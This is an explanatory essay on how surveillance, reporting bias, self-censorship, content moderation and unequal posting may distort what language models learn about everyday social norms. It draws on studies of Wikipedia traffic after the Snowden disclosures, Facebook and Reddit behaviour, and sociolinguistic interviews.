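# Do surveillance and content moderation change what AI models learn about human norms?

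## How could monitoring change the norms a model learns?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about human conduct from records of it. A model's training corpus is the collection of text, images or logs it learns from. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each word in the corpus from the words before it. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the actual next word more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but has no built-in tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and people's ratings of which answers they prefer.

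During pretraining, a base model learns how people behave on buses or at funerals from the same text it learns grammar from. People wrote some of that text knowing that an employer, a platform or a government might read it, and some of what people wrote disappeared before any developer could collect it. A model could therefore learn its corpus perfectly and still have a skewed picture of ordinary conduct.

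### Norms, and norms about enforcing them

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. The psychologists studied littering, where the two can easily differ. At a bus stop where cups and wrappers cover the ground, littering fits the descriptive norm, yet most of the people waiting may disapprove of it.

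A metanorm is a shared expectation about how others will or should respond when someone breaks a norm. At the bus stop, the metanorm may well be to ignore the breach. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people to rate four responses to a breach: an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing.

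When researchers ask how people respond to norm violations, the most common answer is often that they do nothing. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people what onlookers would do and should do about 450 everyday violations. For onlookers who were strangers, 60% of responses were inaction and 8% were confrontation. For family and close friends, 22% were inaction and 35% were confrontation. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 adults in Quebec, nearly all of them women, how they would react to a set of violations. They chose inaction 73% of the time and confrontation 10%. These are stated expectations and choices, which may differ from what the same people do in real situations. The pattern is also not universal. In 26 of the 57 countries that Eriksson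 and colleagues surveyed, people rated verbal confrontation as the most appropriate response.

### What "monitored" can mean

Talk of AI learning from a monitored society covers at least three different things.

Surveillance data are records made by monitoring people's conduct, such as camera footage, vehicle recordings and workplace logs. The people recorded may not know they are being monitored. If they do know and act differently because of it, the change is called reactivity.

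People who know they are monitored choose what to write with the likely readers in mind. Anything an employee leaves out of a company chat, for example, will be missing from any data collected from that chat.

Removal affects text that already exists. Platforms take down, demote or label posts (content moderation), states delete or alter what people publish, and model developers discard documents before training (corpus filtering). The text that remains after state censorship (sanitized text) usually reflects both deletion and self-censorship, because people who expect deletion write more carefully. A single post can go through all of these processes before a model is trained on it.

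Researchers have traced fairly directly how state-controlled media affects what models learn about political topics. For everyday matters like litter and loud phone calls, much of the argument still rests on plausible mechanisms rather than direct evidence.

### A simple selection model

A short formula helps keep the routes apart. For any behaviour b,

share of b in the corpus ∝ p(b) × r(b) × k(b)

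p(b) is how often people do b under the conditions of recording, r(b) is the chance that it is recorded, and k(b) is the chance that the record survives into the corpus. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the actual share of b is its product divided by the sum of the products for all the behaviours being compared. The formula is meant as an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

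Suppose 100 people drop litter in front of strangers. In 90 cases the strangers ignore it, and in 10 someone confronts the litterer. Confrontations make better stories, so people write up 30% of them but only 1% of the ignored cases. On average, that gives 3 accounts of confrontation and 0.9 accounts of litter being ignored. Confrontations are therefore 10% of the cases but about 77% of the written accounts (3 out of 3.9). The table varies these conditions.

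| Invented conditions | Confrontations in the corpus | Ignored breaches in the corpus | Share showing confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write up 30% of confrontations and 1% of ignored breaches | 3 | 0.9 | 77% |
| The same, but moderators delete half the accounts of confrontation | 1.5 | 0.9 | 63% |
| Nothing deleted, but writers who know they are monitored write up only 10% of confrontations | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
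| A camera records every case | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| A camera records every case, and half of those who would have spoken up stay silent because of it | 5 | 95 | 5% |

With only two behaviours, the arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of confrontation in real life are 1 to 9. People are 30 times as likely to record a confrontation as the other behaviour, so the odds in the text are 30 to 9. Halving k for confrontations halves those odds to 15 to 9.

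In this example, deletion brings the record closer to how people actually behave, but only because of what the moderators happened to delete. They would have to delete 29 of every 30 accounts of confrontation to bring its share down to the true 10%. If they had instead deleted half the accounts of ignored breaches, the share would have risen to 87%. Whether deletion distorts a corpus depends on which way the corpus already leaned, and the amount deleted is a poor guide to that. Collecting more text doesn't help either. Ten times as many accounts, gathered in the same way, give 30 confrontations and 9 ignored breaches, so the share of confrontation is still 77%.

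The camera rows are the most relevant to surveillance. Monitoring can distort the record because people act differently when watched, but it can also correct the record by capturing ordinary conduct that nobody writes about. Even in the last row, where the camera deters half of the people who would have objected, the footage gives a rate of 5% against a true 10%, which is far closer than the uncensored text. But footage of a silent bystander doesn't show whether the bystander disapproved, so a camera can improve the evidence on what people do while adding very little on what they think of it.

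The formula treats a record as either present or absent, although censors also rewrite records. It also counts every account once, although some passages appear thousands of times in web text.

This kind of selection also influences people. In the second stage of their experiment, Désilets and colleagues showed each participant how 22 other people had reacted to new breaches. The reactions were genuine answers from an earlier pilot study, but the experimenters had picked them so that 15 of the 22 favoured one punishment, which was gossip for some participants and exclusion or confrontation for others. When participants returned to their original scenarios, they chose the favoured punishment more often than before.

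### Reporting bias

The gap between 1% and 30% in the example is a case of reporting bias, the tendency of people to record what is unusual and leave out what is ordinary. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, described it as a problem for programs that tried to learn common sense by counting statements in text. They used Google's counts of short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by about 15 to 1. Such counts are crude, since they include fiction and miss punctual people described in other words, but they clearly don't reflect how often people murder and breathe.

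For crashes, the two researchers could compare the text with real-world figures. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet phrases for plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often. That works out to about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. These ratios are rough because the text isn't confined to one country or year, but the gap between them is still far larger than the thirtyfold gap in the litter example.

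Gordon and Van Durme traced the bias to two pressures on communication. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to say as much as the listener needs and no more. That rules out most of what everybody knows. The other is the wish to be interesting. People are less likely to make something the point of a sentence if they expect it, and more likely to mention it if they care about it, even when it isn't surprising. Unusual facts still go unrecorded if they are trivial. The bias also varies with genre, so a sports page and a business paper over-report different things. A confrontation over litter is unexpected and matters to the person confronted, so it is more likely to be recorded than a wrapper that everyone ignores.

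Text does contain some evidence of what is ordinary. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep daily, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Gordon and Van Durme proposed collecting such presuppositions and disappointed expectations. This method can mislead about metanorms. Someone who writes that nobody said a word when a man dropped his cup probably expected an objection. The method would record that expectation, which in the litter example is wrong nine times out of ten. Gordon and Van Durme also suggested sampling video, which would capture mundane actions that no writer bothers to mention. This would use cameras to correct for what text omits, but they proposed it for common sense in general, not for norms.

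Later work disagrees about how far modern models escape reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) says models overcome it only to some extent. It adds that people who depend on others' words inherit the bias too. For example, blind people's beliefs about the typical colours of animals match the patchy colour information in sighted people's speech. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) discussed bananas, which books call green far more often than yellow. Smaller models amplified such biases, while the largest of that time, GPT-3 and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, began to recover the true typical colours.

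By contrast, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found that larger models and more data did not by themselves teach models what people leave out of image captions. People seldom write where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, or what is absent. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web-scale collection, express a spatial relation in a usable way. Asking annotators for the unstated information did help. The difference from the banana result may be partly that colour words are common in captions and mean much the same from one object to the next, so a model can work out that bananas are yellow even if it has rarely read so. The word "before" is harder to learn this way because the scenes before a game and before an exam look nothing alike. Ignoring a breach seems closer to "before" than to colour, since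 silence looks different in every setting and hardly anyone describes it. But these studies measured colours, events and spatial relations, so extending their results to manners is a guess.

### Why frequent need not mean normal

A model does not have to treat behavior that appears often in text, such as murder, as normal. A model that predicts text learns what follows in a given context, and a crime report, a diary and a table of survey results are different contexts. If the corpus includes both anecdotes and surveys, the model can learn that anecdotes mostly describe confrontation while surveys find mostly inaction. It also learns from explicit comment, since accounts of murder express horror, report arrests and remark on how rare murder is.

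In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) base a general account of norm-following on this kind of prediction. They model people as if each had a language model in the head. On this view, a person acts by completing a pattern rather than by weighing up rewards, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she becomes more likely to eat the banana.

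Approval and disapproval also enter as context. Formally, information from other people is a sanction if it makes an action that would otherwise have been the more probable choice the less probable one. When someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the remark changes the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister neither hears it nor suffers from it. In this theory, behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. Norms that people can put into words, such as laws, work when someone recalls them. Repetition builds norms that are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation, into the network itself, which for a language model means its weights.

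Frequency still matters to some extent in this theory. People reproduce conventions because of their past examples, known in the theory as the weight of precedent, and an alternative becomes steadily more likely as it makes up more of the remembered examples. Leibo and colleagues also assume that a model with a large enough cultural corpus is a good approximation of what adults in that culture would do in familiar situations. The litter example casts doubt on that assumption, because even an enormous corpus can contain the wrong precedents.

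Records of enforcement seem especially prone to distortion. When a corpus describes more murders than hugs, commentary can correct the impression this gives. Commentary helps much less when a corpus describes more arguments about litter than occasions when people let it pass, because few people write that they said nothing and were right to. If sanctioning is what makes a behaviour a norm, errors about sanctioning affect the core of what the model has learned about norms. Such errors would fit the finding by Rai and colleagues that current models predict more punishment than people do, though other causes could produce the same result.

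People's sense of what is normal reflects both what is common and what they consider ideal. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked separate groups for the average, the ideal and the "normal" amount of 20 everyday things. Respondents put the average amount of television at about four hours a day but the normal amount at about three, which was closer to the ideal. For 14 of the 20 items, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, found a similar pull in language models. In one test, described in their project summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers gave a model 100 examples of an invented activity, "glubbing", with an average of 45 hours, along with grades that favoured high, low or middling amounts. When they asked for a sample, the model's number drifted towards whatever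 the grades favoured, even though the amounts in the examples had not changed and nobody had asked it to aim for good grades. This happened within a single prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining. Across 500 real concepts and 15 models, the drift grew with model size and with post-training.

Post-training weakens the link between corpus and answer in another way. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined assistants whose prompts called for them to choose evenly among several options. The assistants gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, even though such models can describe the right distribution in words. The paper attributes this failure to post-training. An assistant whose corpus showed confrontation in 77% of cases might therefore predict confrontation nearly every time, or hardly ever.

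## Do people write and act differently when they are watched?

The last row of the litter table assumes that half of the people who would otherwise have objected stay silent when there is a camera. That figure is invented, and the argument that monitoring distorts a corpus depends on how large the real one is. Being watched could change both what people do, p(b) in the formula, and what they record, r(b). Researchers have looked for both kinds of change, mostly in political topics, posting habits and pronunciation, and much less in everyday manners.

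### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected users' data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but most people heard of it at about the same time, so researchers could compare what people did before and after they knew. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of surveillance or punishment deters people from doing something lawful.

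*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell about 19%, from 2.78 million before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards.

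A comparison of averages can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted a segmented regression:

views in month t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × after + β₃ × (months since June 2013) + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β₁ is the existing monthly trend, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in the trend. The first estimate of the drop was over 30%, but it included two months with extreme values, when fighting in Gaza sent many readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate drop was about 24%, and views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month.

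English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June. Penney therefore narrowed the set to the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive and compared them with articles on related but harmless subjects.

| Group of Wikipedia articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security, mostly agencies | 19%, not statistically significant |
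| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

When Penney corrected for the correlation between neighbouring months, the figure for terrorism barely changed (25%), while the one for domestic security shrank to 7%. The terrorism articles did have an excess drop, but its size depends heavily on the comparison. It is 11 percentage points against Wikipedia as a whole and 24 against infrastructure. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew extra readers to these articles just before the disclosures, so part of the drop may be that interest fading.

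*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, covers Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble. Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10%. In the United States these were the main terms affected, while people elsewhere also searched less for terms that were merely embarrassing. An earlier version of the study had put the fall at 5%. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called the change "small but definite" and said it was a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Google publishes only a scaled index, so outsiders can't tell how many searches disappeared. Few of them can have moved to DuckDuckGo,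 a search engine that advertises its privacy, because it had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

Sören Preibusch reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015). He tracked US searches on Microsoft's Bing, visits to web pages about privacy, and the use of anonymity tools until January 2014. The share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week after Snowden's leaks. The birth of a British prince in July 2013 attracted far more searches than anything connected with privacy. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% but were back to normal by the fifth week. Use of Tor, a network that hides its users' location and browsing, rose by at most 10%, and only in the third to fifth weeks.

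The results are compatible, since Preibusch measured whether people became interested in protecting their privacy and Penney measured whether they avoided a topic. Someone can stop reading about dirty bombs without installing privacy tools. But the results suggest that the effects lasted for very different lengths of time. Interest in privacy faded within weeks, while views of the terrorism articles were still falling 14 months later, if Penney's trend line is right.

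People report more change in surveys than the traffic figures might suggest. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Privacy Strategies* (2015), 22% of US adults said they had changed how they used email, search engines or other technology at least "somewhat" since the disclosures. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey by the writers' organisation PEN in which 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves. Writers who had censored themselves may have been more likely to respond.

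The PEN survey is the most relevant of these studies to training text because it asked about writing. The traffic studies are good evidence that people react to surveillance, but they measured an act that rarely produces public text. When someone avoids a Wikipedia article, the text that a model would be trained on stays the same.

### Posts that people type and never publish

Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, came closer to measuring r(b). For 17 days in July 2012, they tracked 3.9 million users in the United States and Britain. Whenever someone typed at least five characters into a post or comment box and published nothing within ten minutes, the software counted one act of self-censorship. It recorded that the person had typed something, but not what they typed.

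In that time, 71% of users withheld something. They withheld 33% of the posts and 13% of the comments they started. These figures are rough because they count people who were interrupted and posted an hour later as self-censors, and leave out remarks that people thought of but never typed.

Das and Kramer's results fit the idea that people hold back when they are unsure who will read a post. The audience was mostly friends, and the study does not link this behaviour to surveillance by a state or an employer. Das and Kramer also cite a diary study in which 18 Facebook users explained why they had kept things to themselves. The users wanted to avoid arguing, giving offence, boring people or seeming out of character, and some found posting inconvenient.

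As with deletion, the effect on a corpus depends on which posts people withhold, and the reasons recorded in the diaries could skew it either way. Someone who told a stranger to pick up a wrapper might keep quiet to avoid an argument, while someone who ignored the wrapper might keep quiet because the story is dull. The Facebook data contain no text, so they don't show which kind of account people withhold more often.

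### The observer's paradox

In the 1960s, the linguist William Labov wanted to record how New Yorkers normally talked, but a stranger with a tape recorder was likely to make them talk differently. He called this the observer's paradox. Schilling-Estes quotes his description of it in *Stylistic Variation and the Sociolinguistic Interview*: "we have to observe how people speak when they are not being observed".

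Labov varied how much attention people paid to their own speech to see what changed. In his sociolinguistic interviews, people first had a loosely structured conversation, then read aloud a passage, a list of words, and finally pairs of words that differ by a single sound. In his New York study, speakers of every social class moved towards the standard language as the tasks made them more self-conscious, using fewer local features such as dropping the "r".

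Interviewers tried to draw out relaxed speech by getting people so absorbed in a story that they forgot the recorder. Labov's best-known method was to ask speakers about a time they had been in danger of death. Tagliamonte (2025), in *The Sociolinguistic Interview*, explains that many researchers now consider this inappropriate and prefer questions with local appeal. A good one in Northern Ontario was "Have you ever had a run-in with a bear?" Interviewers also move from general questions to personal ones and save questions about language for the end.

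Even a good interview contains a lot of careful speech, so Labov and his students devised a way to separate it from casual speech afterwards. They divided each recording into eight contexts. They expected careful speech in four of them, including direct answers to questions, and casual speech in the other four, including stories and talk about childhood. In interviews with more than 180 people in Philadelphia, pronunciations such as "dis" for "this" were less common than average in all four careful contexts and more common in all four casual ones. "Runnin'" for "running" followed the same pattern except in stories.

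The effect varies more from person to person than those averages show. Cukor-Avila (2022), in *Is the sociolinguistic interview a useful tool for gathering data*, compared different types of interview with 67 African American residents of a Texas community. She looked at how often they left out forms of "to be" and left the "-s" off verbs such as "goes". The type of interview changed how often some people did this and made no difference to others.

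Some critics doubt that people have a natural way of speaking that emerges when they are unobserved. Schilling-Estes describes a young Black man from North Carolina, "Alex", telling a lively story about his first night in a university dormitory. By Labov's criteria, this should be his most natural speech. But he imitates a white friend, including the friend's vowels, and then arguably performs his own voice as well. On this view, people always shape their speech for someone, so even relaxed talk among friends is a performance.

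The same objection applies to written text. Nearly everything on the web was written for a reader, so there is no record of unobserved life to compare a corpus with. Reactivity can only be measured by comparing one setting with another, such as a public post with a private message, or an interview with a chat in the kitchen. The linguists' results also concern how people talk, not necessarily what they think. A person who says "running" to a researcher and "runnin'" at home may have the same opinions about litter in both places.

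### After a moderator removes a post

Having a post removed is a more direct signal than being surveilled, because the person learns that someone saw that particular post and objected to it. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) tracked what users did after 11.8 million moderation events on the discussion site Reddit between 2021 and 2025, and scored each user from 0 to 1 on three outcomes.

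Self-censorship meant a lasting fall in posting. The score reaches one half when someone's posting drops to about a sixth of its earlier level, a steeper fall than 95% of Reddit users show from month to month. Resistance meant that moderators kept removing an unusually high share of the user's contributions. Compliance was whatever remained:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

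After removals for faulty formatting, the average scores were 0.081 for self-censorship and 0.878 for compliance. After removals for harmful or illegal content, they were 0.145 for self-censorship, 0.097 for resistance and 0.765 for compliance. The formula gives a self-censorship score of 0.065 even to a user whose posting doesn't change at all, so the average after formatting removals is barely above that baseline. A "compliant" user is one who kept posting without further trouble, and Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the content of the later posts changed.

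Self-censorship also varied with who removed the post. It was lowest when a bot did and highest when a shared "modteam" account did, with an average difference of 0.085. The researchers suggest that people take an automated decision less personally and feel that appealing to an anonymous team is pointless. The data are observational, so the people moderated by bots may have already differed from the rest.

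About half of the events concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of "karma" (the points that Reddit users earn from each other's votes), rather than anything the person wrote. Only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content. This very large study therefore mainly shows how people respond to a bureaucratic obstacle, and they mostly carry on.

Some people keep discussing moderated topics by changing their words. Automated moderation often searches for listed words or uses a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples which posts to flag. Lau (2022) argues in *Content moderation as language policy* that such systems act in practice as a language policy, because they determine which words people can share and lead users to invent new ones. People write "unalive" for "kill", for example, or replace letters with digits or symbols. Lau's argument is about policy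 and doesn't establish how common these substitutions are.

When people disguise a word instead of staying silent, their account of the event stays in the corpus, but a search for "kill" would miss it if they wrote "unalive". A model that reads "unalive" in enough sentences can probably learn what it means. It may be slower to learn that the writer chose the word to get past a filter and would have said "kill" to a friend.

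### When watching has little effect

Later research has cast doubt on some of the most famous evidence that observation changes behaviour. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) put pictures of eyes or flowers above an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes as in the weeks with flowers. But when Northover and colleagues (2017) pooled the experiments on such images, they reached the conclusion in their title, *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*. Pictures of eyes can't report anyone, so this result provides little evidence about how people behave when an employer watches them on camera.

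Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert tested a more realistic threat, the risk that embarrassing information about a person would appear online. According to Penney, they found little sign that this risk made people conform. But participants had some choice about their exposure, and those who already behaved conventionally may have been more willing to accept it.

The kind of monitoring probably also matters. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker concede that a driver learns more about the government's interest in him from a police car by the road than from a programme that collects everyone's data. They still conclude that mass surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect, but their comparison is a reason to expect a weaker effect on each person than more direct monitoring would have.

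People also get used to being watched. Labov's interviews depended on this, since the best material came when speakers forgot the recorder. Oulasvirta and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households for six months and also logged their phones and computers. The residents gradually got used to the surveillance, even those who disliked it, though some found ways to keep things private. Habituation would therefore make the footage more representative only if people returned to their old behaviour in front of the camera, rather than settling into doing certain things elsewhere.

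Anonymity has the opposite effect to being watched. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (2004), the psychologist John Suler described how people who feel unidentifiable online disclose more about themselves and are also ruder than they would be in person. An anonymous forum may therefore contain both confessions that people wouldn't make to an interviewer and hostility that they wouldn't show in public. This matters for metanorms because a person who always ignores litter in the street may denounce litterers under a pseudonym.

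### How much could these shifts matter?

The best-supported change is that people avoid topics they think could get them into trouble. This shift is somewhere between 5% and 25%, and it may have lasted a few weeks or more than a year. People also use more standard speech as soon as they pay attention to how they are speaking, but they relax again within the same conversation. Routine withholding of posts has a larger effect, but it happens all the time and doesn't clearly shift what people post in any one direction.

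In the litter example, 77% of the written accounts showed confrontation, while the true rate was 10%. If fear of surveillance removed 10% of the confrontation accounts, their share would fall to 75%. If it removed 26%, the largest drop in Penney's final comparison, the share would fall to 71%. On an extreme reading of the Facebook figures, people would withhold a third of the confrontation accounts and none of the others, and the share would still be 69%. These shifts are small compared with the effect of people being thirty times as likely to write about an incident when it involves confrontation.

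This calculation is about text, and the studies behind it all observed people. None trained a model on what people wrote before and after they knew they were being watched, so none shows that a model learns the change. The percentages also come from terrorism articles and Facebook posts, and nobody has measured how much surveillance changes what people write about litter. The result would be quite different for a subject on which almost everyone stays silent, because even a very large corpus might then contain hardly any honest accounts.

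## Whose conduct do online platforms record, and in what language?

The litter example assumed that everyone involved in a confrontation was equally likely to write about it. Online, most people write little or nothing, and those who do write choose their words for readers they mostly can't see. A corpus of public posts would therefore differ from ordinary life even if nobody feared surveillance and no moderator deleted anything.

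### Which English does a model learn?

Linguists call any type of language a variety, whether it is English as a whole or the speeches of one politician. In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model learns the variety its corpus represents, even if the developers don't know which variety that is.

A variety of language can be treated as a population of texts, such as novels, emails or conversations, defined by dialect, register and period. Dialect depends on the social background of the people speaking or writing, such as their region, class or ethnicity. Register depends on the situation, such as a phone call or a sermon, and period depends on when the text was produced. Dialect and register vary independently. For example, a woman from Glasgow writes a job application in one register and a message to her sister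 in another, though her background is the same in both.

A corpus is a sample from such a population, and it can represent that population poorly. In the preprint of the paper, Grieve and colleagues (2024) imagine a few transcripts and emails collected in Great Britain, which would represent British English, "just not very well". They want developers to decide which variety a model should learn, identify the smaller varieties within it, and collect texts that represent each one, much as pollsters sample every region and age group. Developers who take whatever is easiest to download will usually get a less representative corpus.

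This advice is hard to follow for everyday language. A developer would need to know how much of English consists of family arguments, work emails and remarks at bus stops, and nobody keeps such a count. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* is also a position paper. Grieve and colleagues did not compare two models trained on different samples to measure how much a better sample would help.

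In the litter example, register probably matters more than dialect. A thread of complaints about neighbours, a council's annual report and a chat on the way home could all be about the same dropped wrapper, but would give very different impressions of how people respond to it.

### Writing for everyone at once

The linguist Allan Bell proposed in 1984 that people change their style mainly in response to their listeners, a theory known as audience design. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, describes a test of this theory on Twitter, in which Pavalanathan and Eisenstein counted regional words and Twitter slang. People used more of both in tweets that mentioned another user, which usually have a small audience, and fewer in tweets with hashtags, which strangers can find. They also used more when writing to someone in the same metropolitan area. In a Georgia Tech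 press release, Eisenstein said that for many users this was a matter of "reserving standard English for the right social situations" and not of ability.

People talking face to face can usually see who is listening, but a public post may reach a friend, a manager, a parent and a hostile stranger at once. Marwick and boyd, in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, studied how Twitter users cope with this merging of audiences, known as context collapse. Some users aimed a post at several audiences, and some concealed what a post was about. Marwick and boyd point out that privacy settings don't fully solve the problem, because even a private account brings together groups who would not normally meet.

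Context collapse can also make text more informative. *Computational Sociolinguistics* reports Bamman and Smith's finding that people tend to add the hashtag "#sarcasm" when they know their audience less well. A model might need that label to recognize sarcasm that friends understand without it.

People sometimes use a minority language more when they write for a wide audience. *Sí o no, què penses?* (2018), a study of tweets about Catalan independence, found that people used less Catalan in replies than in tweets with hashtags. In that debate, writing in Catalan was itself a public statement. *Topic and audience effects on distinctively Scottish vocabulary usage in Twitter data* (2017) separated the effects of topic and audience and found that each affected how often people used Scottish words, but some of the effects differed between two groups of users. Applying one fixed correction to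 public posts therefore couldn't show how people talk in private.

Private talk is largely missing from corpora. Most of the open corpora that researchers can inspect come mainly from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages, which doesn't include family group chats or kitchen conversations. This gap could distort what models learn about metanorms. Gossip is one of the responses to a breach that Eriksson and colleagues asked about, and because people mostly gossip in private, a public corpus probably contains too little of it compared with open denunciation.

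People may also be moving more of their conversation to places where it is harder to collect. In Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 49% of adult social media users in the UK said they actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its survey method between those years and calls the trend only indicative. Some of the people it interviewed at length had stopped posting, and others preferred temporary posts, such as Instagram Stories, which often disappear before anyone can collect them.

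### A few people write most of the posts

Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in the review *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline and give people a false idea of what others think. They cite findings that 3% of accounts produce 33% of content, 10% of users produce 97% of political posts, and 1% of communities start 74% of conflicts, though the studies behind these figures counted quite different things.

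In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) collected 2.2 billion Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and scored most of them with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a text is. They called an account abusive if it posted even one comment that scored above 0.9 out of 1 for severe toxicity. Abusive accounts made up 3.1% of all accounts and wrote 33.3% of all comments. On average, they wrote about 16 times as many comments as other accounts.

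Only about one in 40 comments from abusive accounts was toxic, and toxic comments made up just 0.8% of all comments. Accounts that posted only a handful of toxic comments each wrote 71% of them. The 33% figure therefore reflects how much occasionally abusive people write about other things.

The 3.1% figure depends on the cut-off. When Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data with looser thresholds in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, the share of accounts with at least one toxic comment rose to 13.9% at a threshold of 0.8 and to 33.1% at 0.5. Both figures are probably too high. Kumar and colleagues read samples of comments from accounts they had not called abusive, and confirmed the tool's rating for fewer than a third of the comments scored above those thresholds.

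The 97% comes from Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), which followed 2,427 US adults with public accounts for a year. That figure covers only tweets that mentioned national politics, which were 13% of the total. In a later sample that covered tweets on any subject, Pew Research Center (2021) found that the most active quarter of US adults on Twitter also wrote 97% of all tweets.

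*Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018) examined cases on Reddit in which hostility in one community led its members to comment in another. Fewer than 1% of 36,000 communities started 74% of these conflicts. These figures describe communities, not individual people.

Unequal posting distorts a corpus only if the people who post most differ from everyone else. Suppose 30% of heavy posters and 10% of other people would confront a litterer, and everyone's posts reflect what they would do. The table shows the result when the two groups post as unequally as in the Reddit and Pew data.

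| Invented conduct, real posting shares | Would confront, counting people | Would confront, counting posts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% of accounts write 33.3% of comments (Reddit) | 11% | 17% |
| 10% of users write 97% of tweets (national politics on Twitter) | 12% | 29% |
| Either case, if heavy posters behave like everyone else | 10% | 10% |

Heavy posters do differ from other users in politics. When Pew Research Center asked the same users what they thought of President Trump, the 55% who strongly disapproved wrote 72% of the political tweets, while the 26% with mild opinions either way wrote only 3%. People aged 65 and over were 8% of users and wrote 33% of the political tweets.

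The loss of mild opinions seems the most likely of these patterns to carry over to everyday norms. Someone who finds litter slightly annoying has little reason to post about it, while someone furious may post every week. But this extrapolates from politics, since none of these studies counted posts about ordinary manners.

### Mistaking a vocal minority for the majority

Readers of social media see posts but have to guess how many people wrote them. In the first of three surveys, Lee and colleagues asked 295 Americans about the Reddit data. On average, they guessed that 38% of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, but the actual figure by that definition was 3%. Their guess about how much of all content those accounts wrote was much closer, at 38% against an actual 33%. They seem to have attributed a roughly accurate volume of content to far too many people.

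A second survey tested whether people had misunderstood what counted as toxic. Participants classified 20 sample comments accurately but still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments.

Readers can also overestimate the outrage in a single post. The psychologist William Brady asked people on Twitter how outraged they were at the time they posted, then showed their messages to observers, who inferred more outrage than the posters had reported. In follow-up experiments, such misreadings made a whole group look angrier and its norms more hostile.

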